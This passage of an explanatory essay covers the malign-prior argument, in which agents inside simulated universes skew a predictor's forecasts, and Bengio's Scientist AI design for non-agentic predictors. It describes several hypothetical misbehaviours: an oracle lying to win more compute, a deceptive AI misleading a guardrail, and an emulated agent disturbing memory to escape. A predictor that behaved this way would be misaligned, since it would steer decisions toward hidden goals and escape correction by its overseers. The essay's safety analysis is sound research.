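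The competitor starts with a much simpler universe. Christiano guessed that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, might need only two to four internal states to produce a universe that can support life. Given enough time, a civilization evolves there and spreads. Its scientists find that their physics is very simple, so they conclude that the program generating their universe has a high weight in the Solomonoff prior. They also realise that somebody in another universe may be using that prior to make decisions.

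The civilization then works out which decisions these might be and what data the predictors would have seen. It picks one of those data streams at random and reproduces it in whichever part of its universe the program outputs. Nearly all such attempts match nothing, but a few reproduce the camera's data exactly, and these gain weight as hypotheses that predicted badly lose theirs. When the decision is important enough, the civilization outputs a false prediction, which might, for example, lead the people with the camera to build an AI that serves the civilization's goals.

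If the civilization chooses its strategy at random, a strategy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen adds only 10 bits. The civilization also saves bits by ignoring unimportant data. If only one stream in a quadrillion feeds into an important decision, concentrating on those streams saves about 50 bits compared with picking the camera out of all of them. Christiano thought that civilizations of this kind might start with a combined weight of more than one in a million, or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits.

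Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020) reduces the argument to three claims: many of the programs contain agents with preferences, these agents will try to influence the prior, and they will be able to. Xu suggests the agents should look for people whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe an especially short description. Since program length depends on the programming language, some users of the prior are much easier targets than others.

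These agents are emulated in full detail. Running the hypothesis means running their universe, including their brains, so all their beliefs about predictors are computed too. They reach these beliefs without finding any flaw in their surroundings. The simple physics of their universe makes them take the possibility seriously, and they act on it for the same reason as the game theorist, because trying takes little effort and could gain them a lot.

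### Leaving out the civilization

AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter think a simpler hypothesis would beat the one that contains the civilization. The civilization draws its streams of data from some distribution over important, exploitable places, and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) asks why a program could not sample from that distribution directly. The direct program would make the same predictions without describing a universe whose inhabitants decide to do the sampling, so it would contain nobody waiting to make a false prediction.

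Cohen and Hutter add that the scheme requires rather unusual agents, who must be willing to spend a lot of resources on it without ever finding out whether it worked. The difficulty of picking out the camera does not favour the civilization, because the civilization has to pick out the right camera too. And if the civilization were the simplest explanation of the camera's data, people should conclude by the same reasoning that some distant intelligence has chosen everything they have ever seen.

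Christiano answered that the direct program has to include a description of the prior, and that describing a prior within itself takes many bits. He expected the description of a simple universe to be shorter, because its inhabitants would work out the prior for themselves. Cohen thought describing the universe and its inhabitants would involve the same overhead, since the language that makes a universe simple to describe may be clumsy for describing how its inhabitants get from physics to the right prior.

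The rough estimates from their debate involve a lot of guesswork. One set assigned 18 bits to agents emerging, 18 to the program producing no output before then, 40 to the agents guessing which output they control, 15 to their deciding to imitate other people's data, and 5 to their deciding on a false prediction. That is 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program. With a difference of 66 bits, the civilization could shift a forecast by less than one part in 10¹⁹. But the plausible range for the direct program ran from 18 to 100 bits, and the lowest figures for the civilization add up to 47, so the civilization could need fewer bits than the direct program.

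### An output that nobody inside can see

The largest of those estimates, 40 bits, is for finding the output. In a Turing machine, a program works on one set of tapes and writes its output to a separate tape that it can never read. Cohen argued in 2021 that the inhabitants of a simulated universe therefore have no evidence about which events in their world affect the output, or whether a given event would write a 0 or a 1. Building a monument at some mathematically special spot would be pointless if the output tape recorded something else.

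He had a second argument about motive. Inhabitants who believe that somebody is still running their universe must also believe that its output has been accurate so far without their help. Their safest course would be to change nothing. A deliberate error might end the simulation, and they would be taking that risk for an effect they could neither predict nor observe.

Christiano replied that the civilization can try many outputs at once. It might build huge structures, run experiments at extreme energies, or control whichever physical quantities would be easiest for a program to read. Only a tiny fraction of all possible output rules would pick up any of these signals, but he was confident that a much smaller fraction would pick up a particular camera on Earth, which its makers built without knowing anything about the underlying program. The attempt also doesn't need wide support within the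 civilization, since a 1 in 100 chance that it goes ahead lowers the hypothesis's weight by about 7 bits.

Nobody has calculated either fraction, but Cohen's objection shows that full emulation is not enough to give an agent influence. The agent may correctly believe that it lives in a program and still not know which of its actions the predictor will read.

### Reasoning about a predictor too large to run

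The agents also have to reason about the Solomonoff prior, which no computer can calculate. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that this undermines the whole argument. Agents inside a program can only simulate people who use some computable substitute for the prior. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it produces its first useful bit is very slow. So the agents could influence the Solomonoff prior but couldn't reason about it well enough to use that influence. They could reason about the practical substitute, but they would have hardly any weight in it.

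Suppose a speed penalty deducts one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. A universe that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to produce a civilization then loses about 292 bits compared with a program that takes a trillion steps. A hypothesis that predicted 0.1 bit better per observation would make up for this after about 2,920 observations. But a civilization that perfectly imitates a camera predicts no better than the correct hypothesis, so it could never make up the difference.

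The same post describes a timing problem. A civilization that simulates the predictor's universe to see what the predictor does will eventually have to simulate itself, as one of the predictor's hypotheses. That inner copy runs more slowly than the original, so by the time the civilization sees its copy's output, it has long since produced its own. Wolpert's computer had the same problem, because it could only finish describing its universe after the moment it was describing.

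A commenter answered that the agents do not need to run the predictor. In the same way, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without recreating the government and its experts. Even if the agents inside the program are emulated down to the last particle, a coarse model of the predictor could be enough for them.

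In nostalgebraist's view, the argument depends on whether such a gap exists between running a predictor and understanding it well enough to steer it, and nobody had shown that it does. He was also wary of assuming that the agents' approximation would be good enough. The thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing is a tiny part of the atmosphere, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. He thought small errors might matter as much when a system contains a model of itself.

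### What more data can rule out

The Solomonoff prior converges on the truth, but more data may not remove the problem, because the convergence theorems limit only the total error. If the correct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify, the predictor can lose at most about 1,000 bits of accuracy relative to it over all its predictions. Lowering a forecast from 0.6 to 0.1 before an event that then happens loses only 2.6 bits, so the limit allows nearly 400 errors of that size, and a civilization inside a competing hypothesis might need only one.

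Limiting the hypotheses to programs that a real computer could run doesn't remove this weakness. In the discussion under Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which preserves a similar limit on errors. Another objected that a hypothesis containing an agent with goals can predict correctly for as long as the agent likes before making a false prediction. The hypothesis could also make false predictions about options that nobody takes, and then no data would ever count against it.

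The theorems also assume that a computable process generates the data. This assumption fails if the data depend on the predictor's forecasts and those forecasts are uncomputable. A predictor whose released forecasts affect events is in this kind of position, so it has weaker protection than one that only observes.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of such predictors, used to think that the argument described no fault. If the Solomonoff prior gives a high probability to living in a simulation, he reasoned, then perhaps people should too, and there is no attack. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, now thinks that the prior may lead to a mistake that people would not make. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it and runs on a brain or a computer. The Solomonoff prior does not include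 this assumption, so it gives data from a robot's camera a low probability compared with data from the middle of a star, because almost everywhere in the universe there is no robot.

A hypothesis in which intelligent beings chose the data explains why the data come from somewhere interesting. Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the beings' world Adversaria. The beings in Adversaria care only about places where somebody makes decisions, so Adversaria's program can leave out much of the description of Predictoria's location. He compares this to a person who reasons that they would be unlikely to be a conscious being rather than a rock unless a conscious creator had wanted it, and who then tries to please the creator.

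Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes at length, compared the two hypotheses term by term. The length of the program for the real Predictoria is roughly

K(physics) + K(starting conditions) + K(location)

The program for a simulated Predictoria has the same three parts. It can use the same physics, its starting conditions are those of Adversaria, and its location is that of one simulation within Adversaria. It doesn't need to specify the simulation technology, which develops as the universe runs. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations and each has about the same weight as the original, together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. But picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which would cancel that advantage. Dai's comparison therefore relies on the real planet being about as hard to locate as any single simulation.

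Wyeth still has many reservations. The argument requires Adversaria to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilizations that want different things. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria. Moments important enough to interfere with become rarer over time, so a predictor that never sees interference should eventually stop predicting it, though this could take many years. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

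### Guessing about simulators without running them

Most of these objections concern program lengths, output tapes or running times. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument doesn't depend on the predictor running anybody's universe, so being unable to run one would not be enough to escape it. In his version, people deciding whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilization or give in to its demands ask a superintelligent oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

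Based on ordinary evidence, the oracle expects war to go well. But it also reasons that simulating an oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It thinks the most likely reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason this way. It estimates what most simulators want and decides that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. It concludes that the simulators will show it an approving president if people give in and a disapproving one if they fight, so it predicts that giving in will go better.

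Matolcsi writes that the oracle only has to make "reasonable enough guesses" about what is out there, perhaps with the help of a few simulations. It does not need to calculate program lengths. As with coercion through an AI's most probable environment, the oracle ascribes a goal to the simulators and works out how they would pursue it.

Some numbers show how coarse the guesses can be. Let the oracle give war a 0.9 chance of approval in the real world and giving in a 0.2 chance. It puts the probability that it is in one of these simulations at s, and the probability that the simulators side with the aliens at h. Then

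P(approval | war) = 0.9 × (1 − s) + (1 − h) × s

P(approval | giving in) = 0.2 × (1 − s) + h × s

With s at 0.8 and h at 0.7, war gets 0.42 and giving in gets 0.60, which reverses the advice. The calculation uses two guesses about the simulators and doesn't emulate them, so it is a counterexample to the claim that only detailed agent models can distort a forecast in this way. The simulators don't have to notice anything from inside the oracle, because the oracle itself is uncertain about where it is.

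Detail still affects h. An oracle that knows too little about other civilizations to say what they want should set h at 0.5. Both forecasts then move towards one half, to 0.58 and 0.44, but war stays ahead. If the oracle knows slightly more and sets h at 0.55, giving in is ahead only when s is above 0.875. But if s is 0.999, an h of 0.501 is enough to put giving in ahead. A crude model of the simulators therefore protects the forecast while the oracle is moderately unsure whether it is simulated, but hardly at all once the oracle is nearly certain that it is.

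Matolcsi blames part of the problem on asking for probabilities. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while one in a short simulation affects very little, so people should care far more about getting the real one right. He therefore bets as if he were in the real world, even though he thinks he is often more likely to be in a simulation. An oracle that only reports what it expects to observe does not account for this difference in stakes. Making it assume that people exist alongside it would help only partly, because simulating everybody on Earth may still take few resources compared with what the simulators could gain. He adds that none of this is likely to matter in practice for some time.

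The oracle's crudeness could also lower s. Simulators gain nothing from influencing an oracle that can't work out what they want, so they have little reason to simulate one. An oracle that knew its guesses about other civilizations were poor would therefore have reason to think that nobody was simulating it.

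## Predicting an agent without serving its goals

On a third view, whether an agent model does harm depends on how it is connected to the predictor's answers, whatever its level of detail. A model of some simulators that consists of only two guesses can reverse an oracle's advice, while a full emulation of an adviser may do no harm if a council only wants to know what she will recommend.

A predictor can use an agent's goals to forecast what the agent will do. For example, when asked how likely a contractor is to lobby for a new bridge, it works out what would benefit him and answers 0.9. A predictor could also choose its forecasts to serve the agent's goals. When asked how likely it is that the steel in the old bridge is sound, it would then give a low number because that would get the contractor his new bridge.

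In principle, one could tell these cases apart by changing what the contractor wants while keeping the steel and the evidence the same. Forecasts of his lobbying should then change. If the forecast about the steel also changes, the system is using his goal to select its answer. The same test applies to a two-line model of the contractor and to an emulation of him, but it is hard to run on a neural network because one would first have to find where the network represents the contractor.

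In a language model, predicting an agent is close to serving its goals, because the network's output is what a character says. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that training on human text gives models some of the writers' drives, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens these drives. LawZero calls goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed "implicit agency". Scientist AI instead treats a writer's words as data to explain, and its output is the probability of a separate statement. The contractor's goal might still influence a trained network's answer in a way its designers never intended, but the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues that this is very unlikely.

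### Training on a fixed record

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The training loss is zero only if the predictor Q gives the same probability as the posterior Pₙ for every question. The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but the formula does not depend on what happens after someone releases a forecast.

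In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasted this with an oracle that designers reward for making good predictions throughout its future. Such an oracle could gain by lying now, if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

A predictor can be selected for the consequences of its forecasts even if no system plans anything. Suppose the council's staff try out two versions of a predictor on ten doubtful bridges. One forecasts that all ten will close, so the council closes them and the forecasts come true. The other forecasts that all ten will stay open and is right about eight. If the staff keep the version with the better record, they have selected the one whose forecasts cause bridges to close.

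Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that both training and choosing between versions use only the fixed data. Designers may include later observations in a larger dataset, but only as ordinary records for a new training run.

### Swapping futures

Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training ignore the consequences of forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues explain it through their definition of a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A predictor without goals should therefore treat equivalent futures alike.

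To make this exact, Bengio and colleagues consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a swap, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

For example, σ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin to be tossed tomorrow. The predictor must then give each a probability of 0.5. The posterior always satisfies the equation, because the swap changes neither the prior nor the data. A randomly initialised network almost certainly does not satisfy it, so the requirement applies to training, where each update must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

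Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. A number z moves one step right or left at a time, and the predictor's released forecast affects which way z moves. If the forecast probability of a step right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability.

A predictor could use this to bring z to 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever z is below 5 and 1/4 whenever z is above it. The number would drift to 5 and stay nearby. Every forecast would be accurate, so training for accuracy alone cannot exclude this predictor.

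Consequence-invariance does exclude it. The prior treats right and left alike, so one permitted swap is a mirror image around zero. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of a step right, minus one half. Invariance requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

The steering predictor has b(2) = 1/4, so b(−2) would have to be −1/4. But it also pushes right from −2, so b(−2) = 1/4.

The equation does not protect against all steering. A predictor that steers z towards zero satisfies it, because zero is its own mirror image. So does one that steers z towards 5 when z is positive and towards −5 when z is negative. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection depends on how many such swaps people can express in the predictor's language, a question they do not analyse. A new bridge and a repaired one differ in cost, materials and much else, so there may be no swap that exchanges them and preserves every prior probability.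 The equation would then not limit how much the predictor could favour one over the other.

They also set a simpler requirement, that no training signal may reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rule covers bridges as well as coins, but exactly how it relates to the equation is still an open question.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also need an argument about imperfect predictors. Designers specify a harmful event, and a predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail on raises the event's log-odds by more than a set amount, compared with releasing no forecasts. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

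They then sort predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with about the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when networks are initialised at random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which provides no guarantee.

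The proof is short because it only averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small. C_bad should be small because training gets no signal about which predictors are dangerous, and R_shell should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to miss the danger at 100 points in conversations with each of 100 users, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1 in 100 predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They warn that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

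Bengio (2025) used the game of Go to make a similar point in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200.

But a program that looks ahead and picks the best move gets all 100 right for a single reason. Similarly, if an agent model with the goal of harming the chatbot's users controlled the harm estimates, that goal would produce all 10,000 errors. We would then need to estimate how often a network contains an agent model connected in this way. If one in a million predictors in some band does, R_shell is at least one in a million, which is far larger than 10^−20,000.

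The paper's appendix makes the argument more carefully, using geometry. In the simplest case, a band's errors are spread evenly over all questions. If a predictor answers 100,000 questions, of which 1,000 bear on the harm, then on average 1% of its squared error falls on those 1,000. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 5% of its squared error falls on them, the formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below 10^−896.

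The formula no longer supports this conclusion if a network's errors naturally cluster on questions about harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous errors may no longer be rare if they line up with "flat" directions, in which a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. An agent model that distorted only a few important answers would have almost the same average loss, unless training gave those answers extra weight. The design therefore requires a minimum share of training to go to safety questions.

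People have also used counting to argue that AI systems will be dangerous. They reason that an AI that schemes against people could have many different goals, so there are more possible schemers than harmless systems. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this reasoning. The dispute is a reason for caution about Scientist AI too, because the result depends on what one counts. The Go calculation counts sequences of moves, but R_shell depends on how often random settings of a network produce each set of answers, and some sets may be much more common than others.

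Researchers could show that R_shell is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow loss band, but finding none would not show that it is small. The bands that matter most are the hardest to sample, because random networks hardly ever predict as well as trained ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

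### When the best explanation is an agent

The corrosion readings may be high because the contractor tampered with the sensor. A good posterior gives this explanation some weight, so it contains a model of a dishonest man who wants a new bridge. Bengio and colleagues argue that this does not make the posterior dishonest, because updating on data gives it no objective for its own forecasts. Modelling the contractor's goal even works against him here, because the more likely it is that he tampered with the sensor, the weaker the readings are as evidence of corrosion.

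They add that if an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. Such an explanation should also raise the estimated probability of harm, making the guardrail stricter.

For example, let the harm be that the city wastes money on a bridge it does not need, which has a probability of 0.01 if the forecast stays private. If the software releases the forecast, the probability is 0.5 if the contractor tampered and 0.01 if he did not. When tampering has weight w, the estimate after release is

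0.01 + 0.49 × w

A guardrail that allows the log-odds to rise by at most 1 would withhold the forecast once w exceeded about 0.034, so a suspicion of only 3.4% is enough to trigger it.

The predictor averages over hypotheses, so a hypothesis that understates the probability of harm needs most of the weight to make the average low. If it gives a probability of 0.001 and all the others give 0.5, it needs more than 96% of the weight to bring the average below 0.02.

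The civilization in the malign prior argument could get that much weight if its hypothesis fit the record as well as the correct one does and had a description only about 5 bits shorter. The posterior would then predict whatever the civilization was about to output, including its answers about harm, so the civilization's goal would determine the forecast. A perfectly trained predictor would give the same answers, because the fault would be in the posterior.

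Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad, neutral prior should give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure such a plan needs. This is plausible for hypotheses that have to describe the plan, but less convincing for a short program that simulates a universe in which the planners arise as it runs.

### Explanations in words and processes in weights

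The reply about hidden agents works best for coarse hypotheses. For example, "The contractor altered the readings because he wants the contract" is a sentence, so the Explainer can propose it, the predictor can give it a probability, and an auditor can read it. If the Explainer proposes explanations roughly in proportion to their weights, an explanation with a weight of 5% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 samples.

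The predictor also has to keep its numbers consistent. Suppose it gives tampering a probability of 0.3 and says that the steel is sound with probability 0.9 if the contractor tampered and 0.1 if he did not. The overall probability that the steel is sound should then be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the predictor gives 0.05 when asked directly, training penalises the mismatch. The predictor should therefore incur a penalty for an explanation that sounds good but does not support the answer.

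An emulated contractor could be spread through the network's weights, and many steps of his thinking might not correspond to any sentence. The Explainer could correctly summarise him as a man who wants the contract. That summary would explain a forecast of his lobbying without revealing that the same process was also lowering the harm estimates. The network can also answer a question without using the Explainer, which leaves no written explanation to check.

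Bengio concedes this gap, but told 80,000 Hours that he expects honest answers to questions asked in words. In his 2025 talk, he said he could not completely rule out the meanings of the unobserved statements drifting during training. If "harm" came to mean something narrower inside the network, the network's explanations could look sound while its harm estimates were too low. He suggested testing for this by comparing the meanings with those an ordinary language model uses.

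Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that explicit explanations should make goals "harder to hide". Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound for a process that nobody can put into words. Such a process would have to cause many coordinated departures from the posterior to do serious harm, and they argue that predictors like this are rare. Inspection and rarity therefore both guard against harm from coarse hypotheses, but rarity may be the only safeguard against a hidden emulation. Rarity is also weakest as a safeguard there, because an emulation is one of the likeliest single causes of coordinated errors.

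LawZero may also stop the public from asking how agents would behave, mainly to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The network would still contain models of agents, because it needs them to explain its data and answer other questions.

### Whether training on predictions builds only a predictor

AI safety researchers have debated whether a system trained purely to predict could come to act on the world. The debate relies on a distinction between two reasons a computation might include a step. In within-universe processing, a step is there because it contributes to the rest of the computation, and it would be just as useful if the computer sat in a sealed bunker. A step might instead be there because of its effects outside the computation, such as persuading whoever reads the output.

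Training on fixed answers seems to favour within-universe processing. When a language model in training predicts the next word of an old document, nothing it does can change that word. A little processing aimed at the outside world would not improve its score, so gradual training would not strengthen such processing. The system may still search for the best way to make a prediction, but a poor choice would only make its predictions worse.

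The usual way of training neural networks gives some further protection. Suppose a network happened to disturb the computer's memory in a way that raised its recorded score. Backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust the network, uses the intended formula for the score and does not account for the disturbance. It would therefore be no more likely to keep this behavior than to remove it, whereas training by trial and error would keep the behavior and improve it.

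Critics answer that a system can pursue effects on the outside world even if training never selected for that. Training may produce a planner because a planner is a simple way to predict well. Defenders reply that predicting fixed text requires no planning in the real world, so a system that cannot plan should be even simpler. Critics doubt this, because a system that can build models of the world and search over strategies already has most of what planning requires.

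This disagreement matters for R_shell. If a network that predicts well needs little more in order to plan, planners may be common in the low-loss bands, even though they are very rare among random networks in general. That would weaken the case for a small R_shell, although not every planner is dangerous.

The same debate considers a predictor that emulates an agent who believes he lives in a simulation and tries to break out, perhaps by disturbing the computer's memory. One proposed defence is for a capable system to avoid step-by-step emulation of any possibly hostile algorithm it doesn't understand, or to do it only in a secure environment. This defence treats detail as a source of danger, because only an emulation would run the attack. It would come too late if such an agent took control before the system had learned to be careful.

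### Whether the posterior is safe

Even if training reached the posterior exactly, Bengio and colleagues would still have to assume that the posterior is safe to use with the guardrail. Checking each forecast is not enough, because small increases in risk can accumulate. If 500 releases each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 5, and a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would become about a 1 in 70 risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the releases, but leave the details for later work.

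They also measure this risk with the posterior's own probabilities, so a dangerous posterior can pass the test if it has missed a hazard or if a civilization in the dominant hypothesis has concealed one. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

Critics of Scientist AI worry that a more capable AI could mislead the guardrail about the purpose of its actions. The guardrail might then unintentionally underestimate the harm, and the safety bound does not cover such errors when they result from a lack of data or computing power. The deceptive AI's goal would then influence the forecast through the evidence, even though the guardrail had no goal of its own.

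Critics also point out that a predictor's effects on the world could end up in the training data for its next version. Consequence-invariance applies within one training run. If the council builds new bridges because of a forecast, records of those bridges may go into the next dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow this, since the records are ordinary evidence in the new run. But people might fund and retrain only the predictors whose forecasts had pleased them. This would reintroduce selection for consequences, though the selection would happen outside the training code.

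Another objection is that a system cannot learn what causes what from passive data alone. Defenders answer that the order of events and the way people describe causes help a good deal. The objection matters here because the predictor must work out what would happen if the software released forecasts it has never released. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem.

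Finally, the mathematical guarantees require training a network from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they would not hold if developers fine-tuned an existing language model, though he considers this cheaper approach worth trying. The fine-tuned system would start from a network that had already learned to speak for its characters, so the rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks would be weak evidence that it was safe.
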